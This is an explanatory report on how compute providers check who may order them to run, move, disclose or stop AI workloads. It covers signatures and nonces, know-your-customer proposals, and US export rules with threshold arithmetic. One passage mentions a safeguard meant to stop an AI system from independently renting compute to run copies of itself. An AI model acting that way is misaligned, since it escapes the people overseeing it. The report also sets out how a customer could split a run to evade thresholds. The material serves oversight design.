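# How AI compute providers verify who may give them instructions

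## What compute providers are asked to do, and four questions to ask of any instruction

A compute provider supplies computing power for artificial intelligence. It may be a cloud company, a data centre operator, or a reseller of either's capacity. Its largest customers are often AI developers, the companies that train AI models and run them for users. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips in one place, and many developers rent this capacity because such a facility is so expensive to build. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes the provider as an intermediary between developers and governments. A provider can admit a customer, record what the customer uses, and cut the customer off.

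Many parties therefore have reason to order a provider to start machines, copy files, hand over records or end a customer's access. These orders often come from people the provider's staff have never met, over networks that strangers also use. Obeying a fraudulent order may let a thief steal a developer's most valuable file, while ignoring a legitimate one may allow a dangerous or unlawful computation to continue.

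### Who sends instructions

Most instructions come from the customer, either from one of its employees using the provider's website or from a program that sends requests automatically. The program may be an AI agent, which is software that uses an AI model to choose its own steps and can send orders without a person reading each one. Resellers rent capacity in bulk and rent it out again, so the operator of the machines may take orders that begin with a developer it does not know. Governments tell hardware suppliers, the companies that design, make or sell the chips and servers, whom they may sell to.

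On the government side, a regulator is an agency that applies a body of rules. The most important one for AI chips is the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. Courts issue warrants and orders in particular cases. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes an international "pause button" for AI, would add a requirement that providers refuse large amounts of compute to users whose identity they have not checked.

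Some developers own their data centres, so the customer and provider are departments of one company. Heim and colleagues argue that the same rules should cover this internal use. The checks matter there too, because being an employee does not authorise an engineer to give every instruction.

### What the instructions do

The harder an action is to undo, the more a provider has to check before acting. In the table, "model weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it.

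| Instruction | Example | Can the provider undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Grant compute | Start 2,000 chips for a new training run | Partly. It can take back the chips, but the customer keeps whatever it has trained and copied out |
| Change an account | Add an administrator, or replace a lost key | The setting, yes. What the new administrator did in the meantime, perhaps not |
| Move or release data and model weights | Send a trained model to an outside address, or delete a storage volume | A copy that has left, no. A deletion, usually only from a backup |
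| Disclose records | Tell an agency how much compute a customer used | No |
| Stop | Pause a run, or suspend a customer's access | Usually, at the price of lost time, if someone saved the work first |

Disclosing customer information can do harm that a provider cannot undo. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers report each customer's total compute twice a year, to BIS or to accredited auditors. The provider would multiply a chip's peak speed by the share of that speed in use, the number of active seconds and the number of chips. A thousand chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running for 30 days at 40 per cent of peak, perform about 10²⁴ operations. A competitor could use that figure to estimate the size of a training run, and the provider cannot take the figure back once it is disclosed. Heim and colleagues think providers should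 in many cases keep such records in-house and release them only under existing legal authority, such as a warrant.

A stop order, an instruction to pause or end a computation, a service or a customer's access, is easier to reverse. On 12 June 2026 the developer Anthropic announced that the US government had directed it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). By 1 July the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and Anthropic had restored access, as Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, but customers had lost weeks of service. The order went to a developer rather than a compute provider, but a provider could receive one like it.

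### The four questions

A provider can put the same questions to every one of these instructions:

1. Who is the sender?
2. Is the message really theirs, unaltered and fresh?
3. May they order this?
4. What exactly did they order?

People tend to run these together, and the word "verified" makes it worse, since it can refer to any of them.

To answer "who is the sender?", providers establish an identity, mostly in advance, through know-your-customer (KYC) procedures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes these as checks on a customer's identity, owners, key personnel and stated purpose. Authentication means checking that a message or login comes from the party it names. The *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it more narrowly as the person logging in proving that they possess and control something tied to the account, such as a password or a secret key.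 Providers then infer that whoever controls the key is its owner, and this inference fails if the key has been stolen.

Authorisation means checking that the party giving an instruction may order that particular action. For a customer's staff and software, the provider checks the permissions the customer has set. For a government body, it checks legal authority, meaning the body's power in law to require the action. A regulator therefore does not need to be on the customer's list of permissions.

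A yes to one question does not answer the next. Suppose an engineer works for an employer the provider knows well and has logged in properly at the provider's website. If she follows a link in a malicious email in another browser window, the page it opens can send an order to the provider through her open session. The provider knows whose account the order came from, but she did not choose to send it. NIST lists this attack as cross-site request forgery and gives the example of a bank customer who unknowingly authorises a large transfer.

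An authentic order can also come from a sender with no right to give it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), which deals with payments by AI agents, states the rule as "capability is not authority". Suppose a developer sets up an AI agent to tidy old files and, for convenience, gives it a key that also opens the storage holding the model weights. The agent then orders a copy of the weights sent to an outside address. The key is valid and the order did come from the agent, but nobody at the developer gave it permission to release weights.

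A letter from a government can likewise be genuine without being lawful. Anthropic accepted that the June directive came from the US government. Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* reports that the company complied but objected that the directive did not specify the security concerns and that the government had not followed a transparent and fair statutory process. Verifying who sent the directive could not have resolved those objections.

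Finally, authorized people can give an instruction they did not intend. In early 2023, Google staff used an internal tool to set up a private cloud for UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), the staff followed the control procedures but left one field blank. The tool filled the blank with a one-year term, and when the year ended the system deleted the private cloud, although nobody had ordered the deletion. UniSuper had no warning, because Google sent advance notices only for deletions that a customer had requested. The fund's online services were inaccessible for nine days, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*, and the two companies rebuilt the system from backups.

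The recipient can also introduce a mismatch. The directive to Anthropic covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone rather than try to sort its users by nationality, as National Law Review noted. Compute providers have a similar difficulty. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that a provider could easily revoke an account but could not single out one model without looking at the customer's code or data. A provider ordered to stop one model may therefore have to revoke the customer's whole account.

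### Signatures, nonces and replay

Computers can do much of the checking of whether a message is genuine by using digital signatures. The customer creates two linked numbers: a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it gives to the provider. The customer's software then computes a code, called a signature, from the private key and the exact text of a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text, but producing a signature requires the private key. If someone changes even one character of the message, the check fails.

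What a signature does not prevent, as NIST points out in its definition, is replay. An attacker who records a signed message can send it again later, and the copy passes the check because it is identical to the original. The remedy is a nonce, a fresh random number that the sender puts into each message so that no two are alike. An exchange between a provider and an imaginary developer, Larch, would go like this:

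1. When Larch opens its account, the provider confirms that it has Larch's true public key and stores it.
2. On Monday at 14:02 Larch writes "Pause run 118", adds a nonce, the time, and an expiry time of 14:07, and signs the whole.
3. The provider checks the signature against the key it has on file. It checks that the message has not expired and that the nonce is new. Then it pauses the run and notes the nonce.
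4. Larch resumes the run. At 14:05 an attacker sends a copy of the message. The signature fits, but the nonce is on the provider's list, and the provider refuses.
5. On Tuesday the attacker tries again. The message has expired, so the provider can refuse it without having kept Monday's nonces.

Small omissions would break this. *RFC 9421*, the internet standard for signing web requests, warns that a valid signature does not prove that the right party signed. An attacker can sign with their own key, and a provider that accepts whatever key comes with the message will not detect this. The signature must also cover the order itself. If Larch signed only the nonce and the times, an attacker who intercepted the message could attach the same signature to a different order. A provider that fears someone has held a message back to deliver it later can choose a nonce itself and ask Larch to sign again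 with that nonce included, which an attacker with only old messages cannot do.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses a related method. The customer's software signs each request and includes a fingerprint of the contents so that AWS can detect tampering. In most cases, AWS rejects a request that arrives more than five minutes after its timestamp. With only a time limit, an attacker can reuse a copied request until it expires. The ordinary version relies on a secret that both AWS and the customer can use, so it is not a digital signature in the sense above. With any shared secret, an attacker who breaks into the verifier's systems can forge the customer's orders, and the authentication code cannot show which side wrote a disputed message. For requests that span several regions, AWS has a public-key version that requires it to store only the public key.

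None of this helps once a thief has the private key, because the provider can't tell the thief's signatures from the owner's. Replacing keys regularly limits how long a stolen one is useful. For instructions with serious consequences, a provider needs a check that does not depend on the key.

### Acting on a false order, refusing a true one

The people who designed controls for nuclear weapons faced this problem early. The weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and must never work otherwise. Feaver (2017), in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, testimony to a US Senate committee, calls this the "always/never dilemma" and explains that measures to improve one side can compromise the other. Compute providers face the same tradeoff. Requiring three signatures instead of one forces a thief to steal three keys, but it also forces an honest customer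 to reach three people, even at night.

RFC 9421 gives an example in which a message arrives with several signatures, one of them invalid. If the provider accepts any message with at least one valid signature from an expected signer, an attacker needs only one stolen key to get an order through. If it instead rejects any message with an invalid signature, an attacker can block an honest order by adding one.

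Checks that are too strict can also leave a provider unprotected, because people disable them or work around them. RFC 9421 warns that when signatures keep failing for harmless reasons, operators may switch off the checking to get their systems working again. Feaver describes a similar problem in the military, where tighter control from above gives subordinates a stronger incentive to find work-arounds that their superiors do not know about.

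The comparison with nuclear weapons is limited because a missile that wrongly stays in its silo is less destructive than one that wrongly launches, while a compute provider has no fixed default that is safer. Doing nothing is cautious when the request is to release model weights, but may be reckless when the request is to stop a run. Some measures reduce both the risk of obeying a forged instruction and the risk of failing to act on a real one. For example, a telephone line that both sides agreed on beforehand and that is always staffed makes forgeries harder to pass off and real orders quicker to confirm, though it requires money and preparation.

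### A request at 2 a.m.

At 2 a.m. the engineer on duty at a provider receives a message through the ordinary customer interface: "Stop the training run on cluster 7 now. We have an intruder." It was sent under the name of Larch's head of infrastructure.

The engineer first checks who she is. The provider has had a file on Larch since the account opened, and she is a named contact in it. If Larch had rented through a reseller, the file might contain only the reseller's name, and he would have to start with the reseller.

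Next he asks whether the message is hers. The signature fits the key on file, the nonce is new and the message is ninety seconds old, so someone with Larch's key sent it just now. But the message is about an intruder, who may have the key. He therefore makes an out-of-band check, which means confirming the instruction through a second channel agreed beforehand. He rings the number in the file, not the one in the message. If nobody answers, he has to decide how long to wait before pausing. A needless pause would waste Larch's time and money, while a delay may give a real intruder longer to work, so the decision depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

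This time she answers and confirms. Larch's permissions let her pause a run, though not delete one or close the account. (Had the order come from a regulator, Larch's permissions would be beside the point, and he would be looking for the legal authority behind it.)

He still needs to know what she means by "stop". It could mean saving and pausing the run, killing it, giving up the machines, or suspending the whole account. Killing the run loses all work since the last save. Giving up the machines may wipe their disks and erase the traces of the intruder. Pausing the run doesn't prevent an intruder from copying files out of storage. He asks which she wants, and she tells him to save and pause the run, keep the machines as they are, and block all outgoing traffic from Larch's storage. The block is a new order that Larch's permissions reserve for the security team, so he needs a second person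 on the line before he can carry it out.

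## Identifying the customer before granting large amounts of compute

The engineer could call Larch's head of infrastructure because someone had put her name and number on file when the account opened. A provider may not have these details for a customer. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) reported that no US rule at the time required a cloud company to verify who a customer was before giving it access to advanced AI chips. A company that export controls barred from buying the chips could rent time on them. They proposed closing this gap with procedures that banks already use.

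### What banks do

Know-your-customer rules for US banks are based on the Bank Secrecy Act, which Congress amended in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. A bank must have a customer identification programme, a written procedure for establishing who is opening an account. It must also identify and verify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a corporate customer, so that a criminal cannot hide behind a company name. It assesses how risky each customer is and investigates the riskier ones more closely, which is called enhanced due diligence. After the account opens, the bank must monitor activity and report anything suspicious to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury.

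Regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for banks between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston sent the number of reports up sharply. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so people split larger sums across several days or accounts, a practice called structuring. Congress made structuring a crime, but any published threshold encourages it, including a threshold for compute. The system is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022.

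### The version for compute

Egan and Heim would apply the full procedure only to customers above a threshold, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations their chips perform. They suggested starting at about the amount used to train the leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. That threshold would have covered a handful of models, at companies that could afford the expense. The provider can count the operations without opening the customer's files because it already bills by chip type and hour.

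A customer approaching the threshold would give the provider its proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, articles of association, and a list of its directors and senior managers. For key personnel and every beneficial owner, the provider would collect the full name and any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and a government identification number. It would check all this against domestic and foreign government registries. The customer would also say in general terms what it wants the compute for, and the provider would look into anyone the customer planned to sublet it to. Egan and Heim add that the applicant should be a genuine legal entity, to stop an AI system from independently renting machines to run copies of itself.

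The provider would have to report some findings to the government, which would define the "high-risk" profiles. The clearest is a name on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign parties that may not receive certain goods without a licence. Others are funding from an unclear source, a request for far more compute than the most advanced models normally take, or large flows of data to a country of concern. The proposed signs also include a director's current affiliation with a research institution in such a country. Many legitimate companies have such directors, so refusing customers on this basis would turn away many honest ones. The affiliation is more defensible as a reason to ask further questions.

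The provider would keep records of the compute it granted and refused. It would keep watching for customers whose use does not fit their stated purpose, such as one that said it would run a finished model but appears to be training a new one.

A provider can only measure a customer's total use as it accumulates, so Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer that reached 100 per cent without having passed the checks would lose access. They expect this to happen rarely. An order this large costs tens of millions of dollars, buyers reserve the scarce chips in advance, and a sales team usually negotiates the contract, so the provider has a chance to check the customer before it starts using the chips.

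### What a provider already knows

Heim and colleagues used published privacy policies and interviews with companies to survey what compute providers routinely record. The table summarizes their findings.

| Kind of data | What it helps establish | Do providers collect it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details: name, billing address, card, network addresses | Who the customer is | Yes | Much of it |
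| Billing data: type of chip, number, hours | The most compute the customer could have used | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster data: power draw, traffic between machines | The kind of work and its size | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Machine data: how busy each chip and its memory are | The same, more precisely | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| The customer's code and training data | Which model the customer is training, and on what | No | Providers cannot normally inspect it |

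A provider's most reliable records show how much compute a customer uses, but the records that identify the customer are the easiest to fake. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend borrowing enhanced due diligence from banking, which can go as far as commissioning an intelligence report on a customer's owners. This is practical because few customers use such large amounts of compute.

Heim and colleagues describe four roles that compute providers could play. As securers, providers guard the building and the network, which protects a developer's model against opportunistic thieves but probably not against hackers working for a state. As record keepers, they store usage data so that investigators can trace a model to the people who trained it after an accident or a crime. As verifiers, they compare what customers have declared with data from the machines. As enforcers, they slow, limit or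 cut off a customer's work. Heim and colleagues separate verification from enforcement because a provider may find a violation and only report it, or may have to act on police information that its own checks didn't find.

Verification depends on telling training from other kinds of work. Training a leading model keeps tens of thousands of chips almost constantly busy, with regular traffic between the machines and little to the outside. Running a finished model for users also takes many chips, but the pattern differs. A provider could ask the customer to declare what it is doing, use a program to compare the declaration with the cluster's behaviour, and follow up where the two disagree. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, such programs distinguished ten designs of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy. However, the researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves on a few kinds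 of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool the program. Even at 95 per cent accuracy, a provider that checked 400 large jobs would misjudge about 20 of them, and each mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer or missing a run it should have reported.

### The US proposal of January 2024

The US government then proposed to make identity checks compulsory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency...* (2024) is a draft rule for American sellers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which means rented processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) summarised the rule as requiring sellers to identify foreign customers and to report foreign persons' training of certain large AI models. The identification duty has no compute threshold and covers even free trial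 accounts. It was originally aimed at foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them, and move to new ones before investigators arrive.

Suppose Tarn, an imaginary developer in Norway, asks a US provider for 10,000 chips. Its two founders own 40 per cent each, and five employees share the rest. Under the proposal the provider would take these steps:

1. It collects Tarn's name and address, the means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers, and the network addresses from which Tarn uses or administers the account. It collects the same from every applicant, including Americans.
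2. It finds the beneficial owners, defined as individuals who exercise substantial control over the customer or hold at least 25 per cent of it. Both founders qualify. The employees do not, unless one of them in practice runs the company.
3. It works out who is foreign. Tarn and its founders are, so it must verify them. An American customer with no foreign owner would need no verification.
4. It verifies their identities with documents or other evidence of its own choosing, provided that the method lets it form a "reasonable belief" about who they are. The bureau left out national identification numbers as unduly burdensome.
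5. If verification fails, it follows a written plan that covers when to refuse the account, what access Tarn has in the meantime, and when to close an account already open. The plan must also offer a remedy to a genuine customer who fails the check or whose identity someone has stolen.
6. It records the evidence, the methods, the results and how it resolved any discrepancy, and keeps the record for two years after Tarn closes or last uses the account.

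The full written procedure is called the Customer Identification Program. Each year, the provider would certify that it had updated the program and report how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer. Distinguishing foreign customers from American ones is a weak point, because a foreign hacker who passes for an American avoids verification altogether. The bureau asked for comments on whether the required data would let providers make this distinction.

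**Resellers.** An American reseller would count as a provider and have the same duties, though it could adopt the programme of the company whose capacity it sells. The bureau has no direct authority over foreign resellers, so the proposal would bar American providers from selling to any foreign reseller that does not run a programme of the same standard. If the bureau asked for a reseller's programme, the provider would have ten days to produce it. If there were evidence that a reseller was not carrying out its programme, the provider would have 30 days to end the relationship. The proposal exempted foreign subsidiaries of American providers, so Tarn could still rent from one.

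The provider would have to report any transaction that it knew could allow a foreign person to train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would include the customer's identifying details and the existence of the training run. "Knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability, and the bureau would infer it if a provider wilfully avoided the facts. The bureau planned to publish the technical conditions for such a model separately and to update them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, the basis for this part of the proposal, used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

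As a special measure, the Secretary of Commerce could order providers to refuse or place conditions on accounts for a particular foreign person or for customers from an entire country. The Secretary would first need reasonable grounds to find a pattern of malicious cyber activity, and would have to consult other departments and weigh the harm to legitimate business. The measure would take effect 30 days after publication. Heim and colleagues observe that this power responds to past activity and would not require a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later.

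### Revocation, and California's alternative

The bureau had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the presidential instruction behind the proposed reports on AI training and duties concerning foreign resellers. It did not affect the basis for the identity checks on foreign customers or the special measures, which come from Executive Order 13984, an order aimed at hackers that Trump signed in January 2021. A proposed rule binds nobody until the agency issues it in final form, so a provider should check the current status of docket DOC-2021-0007 before treating any of these steps as a legal duty.

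In 2024 California's legislature passed a different scheme in SB 1047, a bill mainly about developers that also placed duties on operators of large computing clusters. Whenever a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, which for a new model meant more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, the operator would have had to establish the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would have had to repeat these checks before each further use on that scale, keep its records for seven years, and show them to the state's Attorney General on request.

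SB 1047 did not distinguish between foreign and American customers, so operators would not have had to sort one from the other. Unlike the federal proposal, it also required operators to be technically able to promptly shut down all the resources a customer was using to train or run models. The bill left open most of what an operator would need to know before using this capability, such as whose order to obey. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53, the law on frontier AI that California adopted a year later, places its duties on developers and has no equivalent of SB 1047's cluster provisions.

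### A run of 10²⁶ operations, whole and split

Suppose that Tarn's chips each have a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieve 40 per cent of it in practice, or 4 × 10¹⁴. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

which is about 69 million chip-hours. On 10,000 chips that comes to 289 days. To finish in 90 days, Tarn would need about 32,000 chips.

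If Tarn rents everything from one provider, the warnings that Egan and Heim propose go off around days 145 and 232, leaving the provider months to complete its checks. But Tarn could split the run between two providers. It could train the first half at provider A, then copy the half-trained model to provider B and finish there, or it could rent 5,000 chips from each and train on both at once. Either way, each provider counts only 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

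Heim and colleagues recommend that providers also measure the rate of use, because a customer who moves from one provider to the next keeps total use low at each but still needs many chips at once. If both providers flag any customer whose chips could complete 10²⁶ operations within a year, the threshold at Tarn's speed is about 7,900 chips.

| How Tarn arranges the run | Warning at 50% | Warning at 80% | Flag for rate |
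|---|---|---|---|
| One provider, 10,000 chips | Day 145 | Day 232 | Day 1 |
| A then B, 10,000 chips at each | At A on day 145, as Tarn leaves; at B on day 289, as the run ends | Never | Day 1 at A, day 145 at B |
| A and B at once, 5,000 chips at each | Day 289, as the run ends | Never | Never |

The rate flag catches, on the first day, the run that moves from A to B, but it misses the run that uses both at once. The providers could lower the threshold to 5,000 chips, but Tarn could add a third provider, and each reduction would flag more customers whose work is of no interest to regulators.

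They could also count each chip at its peak speed instead of its actual speed. 5,000 chips would then reach 10²⁶ operations after 232 days, so both A and B would see Tarn cross the whole threshold before the run ended. This would cause more false alarms, because a customer whose chips run at 40 per cent of peak would cross the threshold after only 4 × 10²⁵ real operations. Overcounting also happens because developers use compute on experiments and failed attempts, and Egan and Heim put the total at two to four times what the final training run takes.

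Splitting a run has drawbacks for Tarn as well. Developers prefer one large cluster because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results over very fast connections. If half the chips are in another company's data centre, the results must travel over outside links, which providers meter and sometimes bill for. Ordinary training sends little traffic over those links, so a heavy, steady flow between A and B could alert both providers to the split. Moving the run from A to B would be harder to detect, since it might involve only a single large transfer. Heim and colleagues warn that such patterns shift as training methods change, and a method that exchanged results less often would make the traffic between A and B harder to notice.

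The most direct remedy is for A and B to share customer information. Competitors who do this risk breaking US antitrust law, so Egan and Heim ask the government for guidance on what it would allow. They also point to private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies learn which names appear on both their customer lists without revealing the others. This would identify Tarn as a shared customer if it had signed up under its own name both times. If it had used a different shell company at each provider, only the beneficial owners would match, and only if both providers had identified them correctly.

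Tarn's run might not have triggered the checks under California's bill, SB 1047. The bill defined a computing cluster as one with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 of these chips. A data centre with 10,000 chips would have had a tenth of that capacity, but it could still complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in under ten months.

### Objections and replies

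The i2Coalition (2024), a trade association of internet infrastructure companies, told the Commerce Department that it had "grave concerns" about the proposed rule, including its effect on users around the world who value the privacy of sensitive personal and commercial information. Heim and colleagues defend their own, narrower scheme on the grounds that it concerns a few large companies, and that privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation protect individuals much more than companies. This argument is persuasive for chip-hours but less so for the founders' home addresses and dates of birth, which a provider would have to hold under Egan and Heim's list. It also doesn't apply to the federal proposal, which covered small accounts of every kind. The bureau's own safeguard was to limit access to the records to people who needed to see them.

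The bureau did not know how many companies would bear the cost of its rule and estimated between 25 and 1,837. The upper figure assumes that every telecommunications reseller in the country also resells cloud capacity, which the bureau thought unlikely. But about 99 per cent of those resellers have 500 employees or fewer, so if the rule did cover them, it would mostly affect small firms. To reduce the burden, the bureau offered to let small resellers adopt their supplier's programme and to let providers that followed good security practices against abuse apply for an exemption. A high compute threshold would reduce the burden more, because a company without thousands of advanced chips cannot supply enough compute for any customer to reach the threshold.

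A harder objection is that the people identity checks are most meant to catch will lie. Several companies told the Commerce Department in 2021 that capable hackers would get around them. The companies are probably right about small accounts opened online with stolen cards. But a customer who wants 10,000 chips for most of a year has more to fake, because it must negotiate with a sales team, pay very large sums from a traceable source and keep up its story for months. Egan and Heim accept that determined actors will still hide behind shell companies. They expected help from a FinCEN rule, due to start in January 2024, that would require companies registered in the United States to report who controls them. In March 2025, however, FinCEN exempted companies created in the United States, so providers now have to do more themselves to find out who controls a customer.

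Some companies warned in 2021 that foreign buyers would move to providers in other countries that don't check customers' identity. Heim and colleagues regard this as a reason for common international rules, modeled on the Financial Action Task force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. They suggest that the United States and its allies could limit access to advanced chips to countries that sign up to the rules. They concede that this might damage the American chip industry and would work only as long as the United States and its allies keep their lead in chips.

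A threshold set at a fixed number of operations goes out of date. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability, so a dangerous model may eventually take too little compute to reach the threshold. Egan and Heim want the government to review the threshold regularly with industry, and they note that it might also rise if society became better at handling the risks. They concede that no reasonable threshold would catch some specialised models that take little compute to train, including ones that raise concerns about biochemical weapons. Newsom gave a similar reason for his veto, saying that a law aimed at the largest models could create a false sense of security about smaller ones. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the smaller models, but the best replies to objections about privacy and cost depend on few customers being above it.

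## Finding out who is really using a data centre

A provider that has identified its customer knows who signed the contract, but somebody else may be using the chips. Companies in China had a strong reason to use the gap that Egan and Heim described, because it let them rent chips abroad that they could not buy. National Law Review (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on shipments to China, and that operators built data centres in the region to supply computing power to China. Renting differs from smuggling because the chips never enter China.

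On 16 November 2026, BIS, the US export-control agency, released a rule against this practice, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". The rule puts much of the burden on the companies that sell the chips, which must find out whom a data centre abroad serves before they ship to it.

### Why the name on the contract is not enough

Suppose a data centre in Norway, Skerry, has three customers. Brae is an Irish company with Irish directors and an Irish bank account, but a group headquartered in Shenzhen owns all its shares through a holding company. Moss is a British reseller with 500 chips and many small customers. Tarn, the Norwegian developer from the previous section, has no Chinese owners and uses every chip itself, but it is training a model for a client in Shanghai and will hand over the weights when the run ends.

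All three have given their true names. Skerry can find Brae's parent by following the ownership records upwards. For Moss, it needs the reseller's customer list and needs to know who owns each customer on it. Neither method would reveal anything about Tarn's client, so Skerry would have to ask Tarn what it is training and for whom.

For a case like Brae's, the banks' check on beneficial owners is a starting point. Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) describes the US rule, in force since 2018. The rule uses the same 25 per cent threshold as the January 2024 proposal, counting indirect holdings, and also requires the bank to identify one individual with significant responsibility for running the customer. Under changes FinCEN proposed on 17 November 2026, the bank could get this information from a third party,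 provided the customer certified its accuracy.

A provider that copied this procedure exactly could miss who owns or controls a customer. If five investors in Shenzhen each own 20 per cent of the customer, none of them reaches the 25 per cent threshold, and the bank might record only the manager's name. Chains of companies cause a similar problem. If a Shenzhen group owns 60 per cent of a holding company that owns 40 per cent of the customer, the group's indirect stake is 0.6 × 0.4 = 24 per cent. But the group controls how the holding company votes its full 40 per cent, which may be enough to control the customer if the other shareholders are small.

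The new export rule is based on where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, and sellers must also look for "direct or indirect ownership or control". A provider therefore needs to identify every company in the ownership chain, the shares and voting rights at each link, and the people at the end of the chain.

### When a sale needs a licence

BIS issued the measure as an interim final rule, which means that it took effect on publication, on 19 November, while the public can still comment until 19 January 2027. It adds section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on exporting sensitive commercial goods. A company needs a BIS licence to export goods, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country if all of these conditions hold:

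1. The goods are advanced AI chips, servers that contain them, or related software and technology.
2. They are going to a data centre outside the United States, in any country.
3. That data centre, alone or together with "linked" ones, provides or will provide access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Total processing performance (TPP) is the measure of a chip's computing power in US export rules, and aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips.
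4. The access is "to or for" companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. They are called covered companies below.
5. The seller has "knowledge" of this, which again includes awareness of a high probability.

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran, Cambodia and Venezuela. National Law Review lists 22, so a seller should check the current regulations instead of relying on a summary. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that Hong Kong counts as part of China.

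The words "to or for" extend the restriction to intermediaries such as Tarn. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the preamble, where BIS explains that the restriction applies to a customer outside the embargoed countries that trains models for a covered company, takes part in the training, or provides models to it. "Providing" could cover much more than training. It might include a developer that only sells a Shanghai company the use of a finished model, and it is unclear from the passage how much of the developer's compute would then count.

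BIS will review applications case by case. It can also notify a company directly that a particular transaction needs a licence.

### Counting to 12,000,000

The TPP of a chip is

TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the numbers).

A multiply-accumulate step is one multiplication and one addition, which is why the formula has a 2. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a TPP of 15,832. That corresponds to 989.5 trillion steps per second on 8-bit numbers, since 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. A group of 757 H100s has an aggregate TPP of 11,984,824, and adding one more brings it to 12,000,656, just over the threshold. National Law Review gives approximate figures for other hardware:

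| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This threshold is far lower than the ones in the previous section. At the speed assumed there, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, 758 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The threshold also measures capacity rather than accumulated work, so a customer cannot stay below it by running a large cluster for only a short time.

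The size of the shipment does not matter either. If a supplier knows that Skerry already provides covered companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP, the supplier needs a licence to sell Skerry even one more server.

Linked data centres are sites whose networks let them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole", according to the definition quoted in Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An operator therefore cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between two of its own linked sites. But a customer that rents 700 H100s from each of two unconnected operators may still stay below it, and the operators may not know about each other.

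BIS also relies on an older provision, section 744.23(a)(3), which since 2023 has required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of the same places. According to the new preamble, this wording always covered chips for a data centre where such a company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50 per cent of the total compute. This test has no minimum size, so it can apply to a data centre well below the new threshold. The table shows how the two tests apply to data centres filled with H100s.

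| Arrangement | Aggregate TPP for covered companies | Over 12,000,000? | Over 50% of compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site with 600 chips, 400 of them for Brae | 6,332,800 | No | Yes (67%) |
| One site with 10,000 chips, 1,000 of them for Brae | 15,832,000 | Yes | No (10%) |
| Two linked sites with 2,000 chips each; each gives 400 to a different subsidiary of one Chinese parent | 12,665,600 | Yes | No (20%) |
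| The same two sites, but the customers have unrelated Chinese parents | 12,665,600 | Unclear | No (20%) |

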